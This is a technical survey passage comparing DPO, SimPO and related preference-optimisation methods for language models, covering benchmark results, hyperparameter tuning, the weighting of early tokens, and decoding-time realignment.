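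The quality of the preferred answers may matter more than how clearly the model separates them from the dispreferred ones. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that better preferred answers consistently improved DPO's results across several tasks, while the quality of the dispreferred answers had comparatively little effect. Developers often choose pairs that differ greatly in quality, and the paper finds that this helps mostly because the preferred answers in such pairs are better.

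## DPO and SimPO compared

A better match between reward and likelihood is useful only if the trained model writes better answers. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO beat DPO on length-controlled win rate by about 4 to 6 points in every setting tested. In a later study that searched more settings for DPO, the two methods were about equal on chat, and DPO was slightly ahead on mathematics.

### The original results

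Meng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, starting either from a model they had fine-tuned themselves (Base) or from the ready-made chat model (Instruct). They later repeated the Llama-3-Instruct setting with a stronger reward model choosing the pairs, and used the same reward model for Gemma 2, a Google chat model with 9 billion parameters. In each cell, DPO's win rate comes first and SimPO's second:

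| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1%, 21.5% | 12.5%, 20.8% | 10.4%, 16.6% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8%, 32.1% | 24.9%, 34.8% | 16.3%, 21.0% |
| Llama-3-Base | 18.2%, 22.0% | 15.5%, 20.3% | 15.9%, 23.4% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3%, 44.7% | 37.9%, 40.5% | 32.6%, 33.8% |
| Llama-3-Instruct, better labels | 48.2%, 53.7% | 47.5%, 47.5% | 35.2%, 36.5% |
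| Gemma 2 | 67.8%, 72.4% | | 58.9%, 59.1% |

On Arena-Hard, SimPO leads DPO by 5 to 8 points in the first three settings, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. With the stronger starting models, the lead is 1.3 points or less. For Gemma 2, the lead depends on the learning rate. SimPO scored slightly below DPO, at 58.3%, with the two other rates that Meng and colleagues tried. They acknowledge that the choice of algorithm matters less when the starting model is strong and the preference data are good.

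The length-controlled lead doesn't shrink in the same way, but part of it reflects shorter answers. With the better labels, the judge preferred the SimPO and DPO Llama models' answers to the baseline's equally often. SimPO's answers averaged 1,777 characters and DPO's 2,000, so SimPO's whole 5.5-point lead comes from the adjustment for length. Being equally preferred with shorter answers is an advantage, but it is different from writing answers that the judge likes more. In the first three settings, SimPO's answers were 13% to 26% longer than DPO's, and its raw lead was larger than its length-controlled lead.

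Meng and colleagues also submitted the Gemma model trained with SimPO to Chatbot Arena, where it ranked 25th and the original Gemma model ranked 36th. This shows that users preferred it to the original. Meng and colleagues did not submit the DPO version, so the rankings can't be used to compare SimPO with DPO.

The hyperparameter search also gave SimPO more chances to find a good setting. It covered four learning rates for both methods, but only three values of β for DPO, compared with 12 combinations of β and γ for SimPO. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly objects that SimPO benefits in comparisons from its additional constants. *ξ-DPO* (2026) argues that SimPO's β and γ are also hard to set, and proposes an objective with a single constant that a developer can compute from the data.

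The number of combinations alone probably doesn't explain SimPO's lead. R-DPO, a variant that keeps the reference model and corrects for the difference in length between the two answers, also had 12 combinations. It scored 17.4% on Mistral-Base, 27.3% on Mistral-Instruct, 17.6% on Llama-3-Base and 41.1% on Llama-3-Instruct, at least 3.6 points below SimPO each time. But R-DPO's search used the same three values of β as DPO's, so if all three were too large, that lowered both methods' scores.

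### The other objectives without a reference model

The same experiments contain a test of the mismatch argument that Meng and colleagues don't stress. RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO all score answers by the trained model's own likelihood. If removing the reference model were enough to improve the text, they should beat DPO as well. These are their length-controlled win rates:

| | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
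|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | 11.6% | 25.3% | 10.8% | 31.3% |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9% | 24.1% | 12.1% | 26.9% |
| CPO | 9.8% | 23.8% | 12.3% | 28.9% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 24.5% | 12.2% | 28.5% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

(The SimPO paper's main table and its appendix assign the Llama-3-Base scores of RRHF, SLiC-HF and CPO to different methods. The appendix values appear here, and all three trail DPO either way.)

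All four trail DPO in every setting and again with the better labels, where they score 34% to 38% against DPO's 48.2%. On Arena-Hard, they also trail DPO in three of the four original settings. In the fourth, Mistral-Instruct, all four beat DPO, and CPO narrowly beats SimPO. CPO's answers to the AlpacaEval prompts were very long in that setting, and Meng and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard favours longer answers because it doesn't correct for length.

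SLiC-HF and CPO use summed log-likelihoods, which did badly in SimPO's ablation, so their low scores are easy to explain. RRHF and ORPO are more interesting because they use average log-likelihoods, as SimPO does. But all four methods have a supervised term that raises the likelihood of a good answer, which SimPO lacks.

That difference could account for most of the gap. Adding such a term to SimPO cut its win rate in the better-label setting from 53.7% to 41.4%, which is 6.8 points below DPO and only about 3 points above RRHF and ORPO. An objective whose reward exactly matches average log-likelihood can therefore still score below DPO because of an unrelated term in its loss.

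Gorbatovski and colleagues ran the experiment in the other direction by removing the supervised term from ORPO. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the preferred answers from UltraFeedback and then applied each objective to the resulting model:

| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO with its supervised term | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| ORPO without it | 24.1% | 15.3% |
| DPO | 23.4% | 17.5% |

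Removing the supervised term from ORPO nearly doubled both of its scores and brought it roughly level with DPO. So the poor results of the older objectives aren't good evidence that removing the reference model does harm. But this version of ORPO has no reference model and uses averaged likelihoods, and it still doesn't clearly beat DPO, which suggests that the mismatch doesn't do much damage.

### Losses in mathematics

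Chat benchmarks miss some of what preference training changes. Meng and colleagues also tested their models on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, with five worked examples in each prompt:

| | Before | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1% | 21.8% | 22.2% | 42.2% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5% | 40.3% | 35.3% | 36.9% |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3% | 38.7% | 31.5% | 50.0% |
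| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7% | 49.8% | 50.7% | 64.6% |
| Llama-3-Instruct, better labels | 68.7% | 54.5% | 55.7% | 66.7% |

DPO and SimPO both lose accuracy in every row, though DPO's loss on Mistral-Instruct is negligible. SimPO does clearly worse than DPO in two settings and about the same in the other three. ORPO's supervised term seems to preserve or even improve mathematical accuracy, but with a much lower chat score. Meng and colleagues ran six tests in all, which also cover general knowledge and common sense. The six-test averages for DPO and SimPO differ by less than a point in each of the four original settings.

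One explanation Meng and colleagues consider is that a preference loss can widen the reward margin without making the preferred answer more likely. The two answers in a mathematics pair may differ by a single token, such as a 4 or a 5 at the end of a sum. If training lowers the likelihood of both answers, it also lowers the likelihood of the correct working they share.

After the release of the SimPO models, users reported that the Llama versions had become worse at specific tasks. Meng and colleagues then trained Llama-3-Instruct at several learning rates and tested the models without worked examples, on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

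| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| SimPO, 4 × 10^−7 | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| SimPO, 5 × 10^−7 | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| SimPO, 10^−6 (released) | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

The released SimPO model had the best chat score and by far the largest losses in accuracy. At half the learning rate, SimPO kept most of the model's mathematical ability, but its win rate was 44.6%, below the 48.2% of the DPO model trained on the better labels. That DPO model had lost 14 points on the five-example version of GSM8K, so this comparison isn't fair to SimPO either. A fair comparison would vary the learning rate for both methods and compare their win rates at the same loss of accuracy.

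Gemma 2 didn't lose mathematical ability. It scored 87.4% on GSM8K before preference training, 88.5% after DPO and between 87.4% and 88.3% after SimPO, depending on the learning rate. Training without a reference model evidently doesn't always reduce mathematical ability, though Meng and colleagues don't know why the two model families differ.

### A wider search over settings

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight preference objectives, tuning each one separately. They fine-tuned pretrained Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B models on the UltraChat dataset, then trained them on UltraFeedback, as in SimPO's Base settings. For most methods, they tried at least six values of β and three or four learning rates. The study's experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total.

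The objectives are grouped by their losses. A pairwise loss, such as DPO's or SimPO's, depends only on the difference between the scores of the two answers. A pointwise loss also depends on the level of each score. ASFT, for example, raises the likelihood of the preferred answer y_w and lowers that of the rejected answer y_l without comparing them. The table shows the best result for each objective, with the standard deviation or the 95% interval in brackets. ORPO and ASFT appear without their supervised terms and with an added constant β.

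| | Loss | Score | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | summed log-ratio | 11.43% (0.58) | 26.82% (0.77) | 19.0% (17.1–20.8) |
| IPO | pairwise | summed log-ratio | 11.24% (0.60) | 28.18% (0.83) | 19.1% (17.5–20.6) |
| SimPO | pairwise | average log-likelihood | 10.56% (0.44) | 27.65% (0.77) | 21.5% (19.6–23.4) |
| ORPO | pairwise | averaged odds | 10.67% (0.50) | 28.25% (0.71) | 20.9% (18.9–22.9) |
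| APO-Zero | pointwise | summed log-ratio | 10.36% (0.53) | 23.15% (0.76) | 17.3% (15.5–19.1) |
| NCA | pointwise | summed log-ratio | 10.33% (0.53) | 23.21% (0.80) | 15.1% (13.6–16.7) |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | summed log-ratio | 10.62% (0.57) | 23.19% (0.82) | 15.2% (13.7–16.8) |
| ASFT | pointwise | averaged odds | 10.63% (0.55) | 20.82% (0.79) | 13.5% (11.9–15.0) |

SimPO's length-controlled win rate is 0.8 points higher than DPO's on the 8B model and 0.9 points lower on the 3B model. Both differences are about the size of the standard deviations. On Arena-Hard, the 8B model scores 2.5 points higher with SimPO than with DPO, but the intervals overlap. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation prompts, a different judge gave both 8B models an average of 5.31 out of 10. When the 3B model summarised Reddit posts, the judge preferred its summary to the reference summary for 458 of 500 posts after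 SimPO training and 456 after DPO training.

Whether the loss was pairwise or pointwise made a larger difference. On the 8B model, the four pairwise objectives averaged a length-controlled win rate 5.1 points higher than the four pointwise ones. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four, only this one gives a gap that large in that direction. On the 3B model, the gap was 0.5 points. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that whether a loss compares the answers matters more than which score it uses.

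Their explanation is that a pointwise loss makes the model use some of its capacity to correct the overall level of the rewards for each prompt. A pairwise loss doesn't require this, because it stays the same when both answers to a prompt gain the same amount of reward. Guo, Li and Chen attribute the falling likelihoods of both answers to this same freedom to shift both rewards together. If both analyses are right, the freedom helps a model learn the ranking but also lets its likelihoods drift.

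### What the wider search says about the reference model

These results don't isolate the effect of the reference model. In the table, every objective with a reference model sums over tokens, and every objective without one averages. Gorbatovski and colleagues kept each method's original treatment of length and didn't include length-normalised DPO. A benefit from averaging could therefore hide a harm from removing the reference model, or the reverse. SimPO's target margin is another difference from DPO. The study shows that SimPO's changes together gain little over a well-tuned DPO, but not what each change contributes.

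On the 8B model, Gorbatovski and colleagues also searched hyperparameters less widely for SimPO than for DPO. They tried six values of β and three learning rates for DPO. For SimPO, they tried seven values of β at one learning rate, with γ fixed at half of β, because Meng and colleagues had already tuned it on the same datasets at that scale. A wider search might have improved SimPO's results slightly.

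DPO's best β was 0.003 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 for Mistral 7B. The smallest value Meng and colleagues tried was 0.01, so they may have underestimated DPO in their Base settings. DPO's win rate rose from the 18.2% they reported for Llama-3-Base to 26.8% on Llama 3.1 8B. SimPO's rose less, from 22.0% to 27.7%. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because the later one used a newer Llama and began from a better fine-tuned model.

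A very small β also reduces the mismatch, because DPO's weight on a pair then falls much more slowly. For the worked pair in the section on the two rankings, the weight when the order changes is 0.44 at β = 0.003 and 0.0004 at β = 0.1.

So a well-tuned DPO may have caught up with SimPO partly because tuning reduced the mismatch that SimPO was meant to fix. Liu, Liu and Cohan's experiment fits this reading, since lowering β greatly improved DPO's likelihood ranking accuracy. If so, the mismatch could do real harm at the usual β of 0.1, but a developer could reduce it by lowering β, without removing the reference model.

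### Mathematics at 7 and 14 billion parameters

Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 models on preference pairs for mathematics, where the tests have checkable answers and need no judge. Averaged over six benchmarks, the scores were:

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 22.2% | 24.0% |
| DPO | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| SimPO | 28.9% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | 29.7% | 32.8% |

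DPO beat SimPO by 1.3 points at both sizes, which is several times the standard deviation between evaluation runs. About 70% of the gap at 14B comes from one benchmark, MinervaMath, where DPO scored 23.7% and SimPO 18.2%. The two scored almost the same on MATH500 and AMC23.

The lack of a reference model probably does not explain SimPO's lower score, because ORPO also has none and matched DPO at 14B. SimPO's best β was 20, the largest value that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried, so a larger one might have closed some of the gap.

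Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found that the order of the two methods changed with model size. Li trained the chat versions of Qwen2.5 on pairs of their own answers to GSM8K's training problems and tested them on its test problems:

| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
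| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |

Li attributes the reversal to scale, but the choice of constants makes SimPO's low scores hard to interpret. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 throughout, which sets a target lead of 5 nats per token for y_w over y_l. At that lead, a typical token of y_w would be about 150 times as probable as one of y_l. Meng and colleagues' target on Mistral-Base was 0.8 nats. Li's settings also give only slightly more weight to pairs the model orders wrongly. A pair that is one nat per token in the wrong order gets a weight of 0.65, and a pair that is one nat in the right order gets 0.60.

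Before training, the 3B model answered 62.9% of the problems correctly when the scoring program accepted any format, but only 10.7% when it accepted only the required one, so the 3B scores mostly measure formatting. Li thinks formatting also helped SimPO at 7B. A software bug made runs with different random seeds identical, so the 7B scores for DPO and SimPO each amount to a single run, and a two-point gap on 1,319 problems could be due to chance.

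Li also tested 20 objectives, including DPO, on the 1.5B model with five runs each. None of the others beat DPO's 49.8% by a statistically significant margin, and only SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%. ORPO and CPO, which also use no reference model, scored 53.9% and 51.4%. Li used published default settings for each method, so the experiment doesn't show how well the objectives could perform with tuning.

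### Other independent comparisons

Some independent results on chat favour SimPO, including those of Im, Danieli and colleagues and of Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser described earlier. But Khorasani and colleagues trained DPO with β = 0.05, more than ten times the best value Gorbatovski and colleagues found for a model of the same size. Better tuning might have narrowed SimPO's lead.

Smaller models show no consistent winner. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) scores answers in eight categories, including mathematics, coding and writing:

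| | Before | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.59 | 4.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.62 | 2.12 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | | 7.39 | 7.33 | 5.41 |

DPO and SimPO score within 0.2 points of each other on every model, and both scored lower than the untrained SmolLM. ORPO collapsed on two of the three models, which also suggests that objectives without a reference model don't all behave alike.

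*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) repeated SimPO's training procedure on two 8-billion-parameter models, using five random seeds for each method. On UltraFeedback, SimPO's preference accuracy was 51.2% and DPO's was 48.0% for one model, while the scores for the other were 49.2% and 49.0%. The paper attributes these results to DPO's frozen reference model becoming out of date as training moves the model away from it, which matters less if the starting model already fits the preferences well. However, preference accuracy measures only how models rank supplied answers, and all four scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

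SimPO also scored one point lower than DPO in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, which used both methods to train an 8B model on pairs that ranked a 3B model's answers above a 1.5B model's. SimPO still improved the starting model by 5.2 points on average, so training on the pairs mattered much more than the choice of objective.

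## The weight of early tokens, and changes to the decoder

SimPO removes the mismatch with average log-likelihood by defining its reward in terms of that quantity. In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that SimPO still shares a wider problem with DPO, which they call the "reward-generation gap". Both rewards score a finished answer, but a decoder generates one token at a time and can't revise earlier ones.

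### Why early tokens matter more

DPO and SimPO give the log-probability of every token in an answer the same weight. Xiao, Chen and colleagues measured uncertainty at each position of answers to UltraFeedback prompts and found it highest at the start. Later tokens are easier to predict because more text comes before them. An early mistake also becomes part of the context for every token after it.

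Suppose a preferred answer has 200 tokens, and its first token decides whether the model corrects a misconception or repeats it. Raising that token's probability from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 1.61 nats to the answer's log-likelihood. Raising each of the other 199 tokens from 0.9 to about 0.907 adds the same amount, so both changes increase DPO's reward equally, and the same is true of SimPO's. But the first change makes the model open with the correction half the time instead of a tenth, while the second only makes one wording of the correction more common.

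Even with equal weights, training affects some tokens more than others. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is one minus its probability, so it is nine times as large for a token at 0.1 as for a token at 0.9. Training therefore already acts more strongly on uncertain tokens, many of which come early. In *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), the KL divergence between three open chat models and their DPO-trained versions was largest at the first tokens and then declined. Shao and colleagues take this as a reason to give early tokens more weight, but it could also mean that DPO already concentrates on them.

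### Cutting both answers to the same length

Xiao, Chen and colleagues propose prefix-oriented equal-length training (POET), which changes the training data but not the loss. It cuts the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter one. In the worked pair, the preferred answer would lose its last 40 tokens. Because lengths differ from pair to pair, training compares answers at many cut-off points, and early tokens appear in more of the comparisons than late ones. The method adds no constants to tune and works with any pairwise objective.

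It also removes the difference between summed and average log-likelihood as rankings, because the two always agree on answers of equal length.

Their theoretical argument for POET treats each partial answer as a state and each new token as an action. The optimal state value V* is the highest expected KL-penalised reward a model can get from a given partial answer onwards. To compare two prefixes of k tokens, they add up each prefix's token rewards, add V* at the prefix's end, and put the two totals into the Bradley-Terry formula. Their theorem is that, for DPO, comparing prefixes this way gives the same optimal policy as comparing whole answers.

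The proof is a cancellation like the one in DPO's own derivation. Write R(k) for β times the sum of the optimal model's log-ratios over the first k tokens. An earlier result on DPO gives the token rewards of a prefix as

V*(prompt) + R(k) − V*(prefix).

Adding V*(prefix) removes the last term. Both answers share a prompt, so V*(prompt) cancels. The probability of preferring one prefix to the other is then σ(R_w(k) − R_l(k)), which is DPO's formula applied to the shortened answers.

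The theorem requires labels that compare prefixes by what they can lead to, but a dataset has labels for whole answers. Suppose β = 1 and all reward comes at the end. From prefix A, the reference model reaches an answer with reward 2 half the time and reward 0 otherwise. From prefix B, it always reaches an answer with reward 1. A is the better prefix, because its value is log(0.5 · e² + 0.5) ≈ 1.43 and B's is 1. But if the dataset happens to contain A's zero-reward answer, the label favours B.

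Nobody can compute V* for a real model, so POET leaves it out and reuses the whole-answer labels. To justify this, Xiao, Chen and colleagues cut 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs at various points, had two fine-tuned models complete the prefixes, and scored the completions with the reward model ArmoRM. On average, the gap in quality between preferred and dispreferred prefixes appeared early, grew with length and then levelled off. They conclude that the difference in V* becomes negligible for long prefixes. This seems to conflict with the example, where V* is the entire value of an unfinished answer. But POET needs only the weaker condition that the better answer usually has the better prefix.

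They tested that condition directly by completing the shortened answer and checking whether it still ranked the same way against the answer that POET had left whole. The ranking stayed the same in 91.4% of pairs for UltraFeedback's original answers, 93.8% for answers written by Llama-3-Instruct, and 98.5% for Llama-3-Instruct answers with better labels. The last figure is probably inflated, because ArmoRM had also selected the preferred and dispreferred answers in that dataset.

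### Results with DPO and SimPO

Each cell below lists the result of standard training first, then the result with POET. DeepSeek-V3 replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, so the win rates aren't comparable with those in earlier sections.

| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base, DPO | 12.9%, 24.7% | 10.6%, 17.7% | 11.2%, 14.6% | 1,569, 1,401 |
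| Mistral-Base, SimPO | 20.0%, 24.2% | 18.0%, 23.7% | 16.0%, 17.4% | 1,777, 1,939 |
| Llama-3-Base, DPO | 16.9%, 28.4% | 14.4%, 21.4% | 18.6%, 25.5% | 1,644, 1,403 |
| Llama-3-Base, SimPO | 28.0%, 33.8% | 25.3%, 32.3% | 13.5%, 14.8% | 1,777, 1,964 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, DPO | 65.9%, 70.4% | 63.3%, 58.2% | 36.3%, 29.1% | 1,998, 1,615 |
| Gemma 2, DPO | 78.4%, 79.7% | 76.1%, 72.2% | 61.2%, 61.7% | 2,026, 1,756 |

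On the two Base models, POET improves every win rate for both objectives. On Mistral-Base, SimPO's 7.1-point lead over DPO in length-controlled win rate under standard training becomes a half-point deficit with POET. If DPO's reference term had caused most of that lead, equalising response lengths shouldn't have eliminated it. On Llama-3-Base, SimPO stays ahead on AlpacaEval 2 but is well behind DPO on Arena-Hard.

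The result for Llama-3-Instruct is much less convincing. DPO's length-controlled win rate rises by 4.5 points, but its raw win rate falls by 5.1 and its Arena-Hard score by 7.2. The answers are 19% shorter, so the apparent improvement comes entirely from the adjustment for length.

POET can also make results worse. With SimPO on Llama-3-Instruct, it lowered the length-controlled win rate by 2.8 points on the dataset where truncation preserved 93.8% of rankings, and raised it by 2.0 points where truncation preserved 98.5%. Xiao, Chen and colleagues infer that POET works best when truncation preserves the rankings, but the largest gains in the table come from UltraFeedback's original answers, where truncation preserved the fewest. They also warn against using POET for tasks such as mathematics, where the end of an answer may determine whether it is correct.

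Safety training is a more natural use, because the first few words usually show whether a model is refusing. After DPO on pairs labelled for safety, Mistral-Base gave safe responses to 45.2% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench test set, compared with 82.1% with POET. For Llama-3-Base, the figure rose from 78.3% to 87.3%.

### Equal length or early tokens

POET equalises length and drops late tokens at the same time, so its results alone can't show which change helps. SamPO is a useful control because it equalises length by picking tokens at random from the longer answer instead of keeping its beginning. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced SamPO to reduce DPO's reliance on length.

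The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Mistral-Base, taken from Xiao, Chen and colleagues' comparison with SamPO and their ablations.

| Tokens that count | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 12.9% | 20.0% |
| Equal numbers, chosen at random (SamPO) | 22.4% | 19.6% |
| First half of each answer | 17.2% | 17.0% |
| Equal-length prefixes (POET) | 24.7% | 24.2% |
| First half of the POET prefixes | 24.9% | 26.1% |

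Most of DPO's improvement with POET seems to come from correcting for length. Equalising the number of tokens without favouring early ones gains 9.5 points, about four fifths of POET's 11.8. The remaining 2.3 points, some of which may be noise, would come from favouring early tokens. Halving the POET prefixes, which concentrates training further on the beginning, adds only 0.2 points. In the SimPO paper, Mistral-Base gained 5.9 points from length-normalised DPO, which also removes most of the length effect without favouring early tokens.

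With SimPO, by contrast, SamPO makes little difference. This is expected, because SimPO already divides by length, and a random sample of tokens has the same expected average as the whole answer. POET still adds 4.2 points.

I think the likely reason is that SimPO divides by length, so when two answers differ in length, it compares averages over different token positions. Suppose the first 100 tokens of any answer average −1.5 nats and later tokens average −0.8. An answer of 100 tokens then has an average log-likelihood of −1.5, and one of 300 tokens has −1.03. The longer answer leads by 0.47 nats per token only because it has more later tokens, while SimPO's whole target lead on Mistral-Base is 0.8. POET removes this advantage by comparing the same positions in both answers, whereas halving each answer separately doesn't. This would also explain why SimPO's answers became longer with POET.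 Under standard SimPO, pairs with a shorter preferred answer start further behind and so get more weight.

Shao and colleagues weight early tokens explicitly. Their method, D²PO, multiplies the log-ratio of the token at position t by 0.98^t, so the weight is down to 0.13 after 100 tokens. With pairs that the models had generated themselves, these were the length-controlled win rates:

| | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral NeMo 12B |
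|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.6% | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| SimPO | 50.3% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| D²PO | 53.5% | 59.7% | 62.1% |
| D²PO without a reference model | 53.9% | 60.8% | 62.4% |

Giving later tokens more weight produced worse results than DPO. But D²PO's weights add up to at most 50 however long the answer is, so two long answers count almost equally, and the method also corrects for length. DPO's β was 0.1 throughout, which may have hurt its results. Xiao, Chen and colleagues got much weaker results from D²PO on Mistral-Base, 15.1% with DPO and 12.5% with SimPO. In each paper, the proposed method does best, but the models and data differ.

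D²PO did about equally well with and without the reference model. Shao and colleagues suggest that the reference model has little effect on the loss when a model writes both answers itself, because the reference gap is then close to zero on average and varies less than in UltraFeedback's original pairs.

The beginning of an answer contains much of the useful training signal. In *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), DPO training on full answers raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 21.5% to 24.9%. Training on only the first half of each answer raised it to 25.2%, but training on only the first quarter gave 21.1%, with no gain. Qi and colleagues warn that training on openings may improve benchmark scores while leaving the rest of the answer poorly aligned.

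The effect of position may also partly reflect which tokens appear there. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that very common tokens carry less information about preferences than rarer ones, wherever they occur. A reward model given only the rarer tokens of each answer still agreed with the human label on 61.4% of pairs.

### Mixing the reference model into decoding

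The methods so far change training to suit the decoder. A developer could instead use the reference model again during decoding. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) does this, though its purpose is to try out several strengths of the KL penalty without retraining.

Their method, DeRa, follows from the formula for the penalised optimum. Changing the penalty from β to β/λ multiplies the exponent r/β by λ. The log-ratio of the trained model supplies r/β, up to a constant, so the new optimum is proportional to

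π_ref(y|x) · (π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))^λ.

Setting λ = 0 gives the reference model, and λ = 1 gives the trained model. Values above 1 exaggerate what training changed, and as λ grows, the ranking of answers approaches the ranking by DPO's reward.

In the worked pair, the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability 78 nats lower than the rejected answer's, and training narrowed that gap by 18 nats. Under the mixture, the preferred answer's log-probability minus the rejected answer's is −78 + 18λ, so the preferred answer is more likely only when λ exceeds about 4.3.

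DeRa mixes the models one token at a time, because normalising the mixture over all possible answers is impossible. It runs both models, adds λ times the trained model's logits to (1 − λ) times the reference model's, and samples from the softmax of the result. If the reference model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the trained model gives them 0.3 and 0.7, DeRa with λ = 2 gives them 0.11 and 0.89. As with temperature, adjusting each token separately only approximates adjusting whole answers.

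Liu, Guo and colleagues tested values of λ from 0.5 to 10 on summaries of Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. For a model trained by reinforcement learning, some values above 1 gave better summaries than λ = 1. For a model trained with DPO, values below 1 worked better, so following the reward more closely made the text worse. They also ran Zephyr, a DPO-trained chat model, on MT-Bench with λ between 0 and 2, and found that λ = 1 was about the best. At λ = 10, Zephyr's text had missing spaces and was losing coherence. A moderate increase in λ should have helped these DPO models if generating without the reference model were holding DPO back.

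DeRa doubles decoding time and memory. Averaging the two models' weights avoids this but gives worse results, so Liu, Guo and colleagues suggest using DeRa to find a good penalty and then retraining once with it. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) instead trains a single model to imitate the mixed distribution, and *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) looks for a way to get the same control from one model without either step.

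Qi and colleagues switch between the DPO model and its reference model instead of mixing their logits. One decoder samples the first tokens from a DPO-trained Llama 3 and the rest from its reference model. Another uses the DPO model only at positions where the two distributions differ by more than a set amount. Both achieved a higher reward than logit mixing at the same KL divergence from the reference. This suggests that the reference model can often continue well once the DPO model has written the opening, though a reward model scored the text rather than a person.

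### Reranking samples by the log-ratio reward

Best-of-N sampling does not change the token probabilities. The model generates N answers, a reward function scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. If the reward is DPO's log-ratio, selection uses the same quantity as training. Choosing from 16 samples can make an answer at most 16 times as likely, so this method is less prone than a large λ to produce text that the model would hardly ever write.

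Choosing among N answers this way requires N times as much generation, plus a pass through the reference model for each answer. *TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation by starting several answers, dropping the weak ones early and branching from the rest. It scores unfinished answers with a weighted sum of a DPO model's token log-ratios, because ordinary reward models are unreliable on them. The POET theorem suggests why log-ratios might do better, since at the optimum they measure how promising a prefix is. On most of the datasets tested, TreeBoN's answers beat those from best-of-N on about 60% of prompts with equal computation. With 6.3% of the computation, they still won on 55% of prompts.

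*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that choosing the top-scoring answer, as a reranker does, can make the effects of a flawed reward worse. The log-ratio has at least one clear flaw, which is that it tends to favor longer answers. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had Zephyr write 16 answers to each prompt and ranked them by the log-ratio, to make new training pairs rather than to pick an answer for a user. The top-ranked answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the bottom-ranked ones.

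Another round of DPO on those pairs raised the length-controlled win rate only from 12.7% to 13.3%. With a penalty of 0.023 per character subtracted from the reward, the same procedure reached 18.9%. So the log-ratio contains useful information about quality, but length can hide most of it.

On 500 pairs of Zephyr's own answers, the log-ratio matched GPT-4o's preference 69.8% of the time. A separate reward model trained on the same data matched it 62.4% of the time, and one trained on 555,000 comparisons matched it 65.6% of the time. This comparison doesn't include Zephyr's own average log-likelihood, so it can't show how much the reference model contributes to the ranking.
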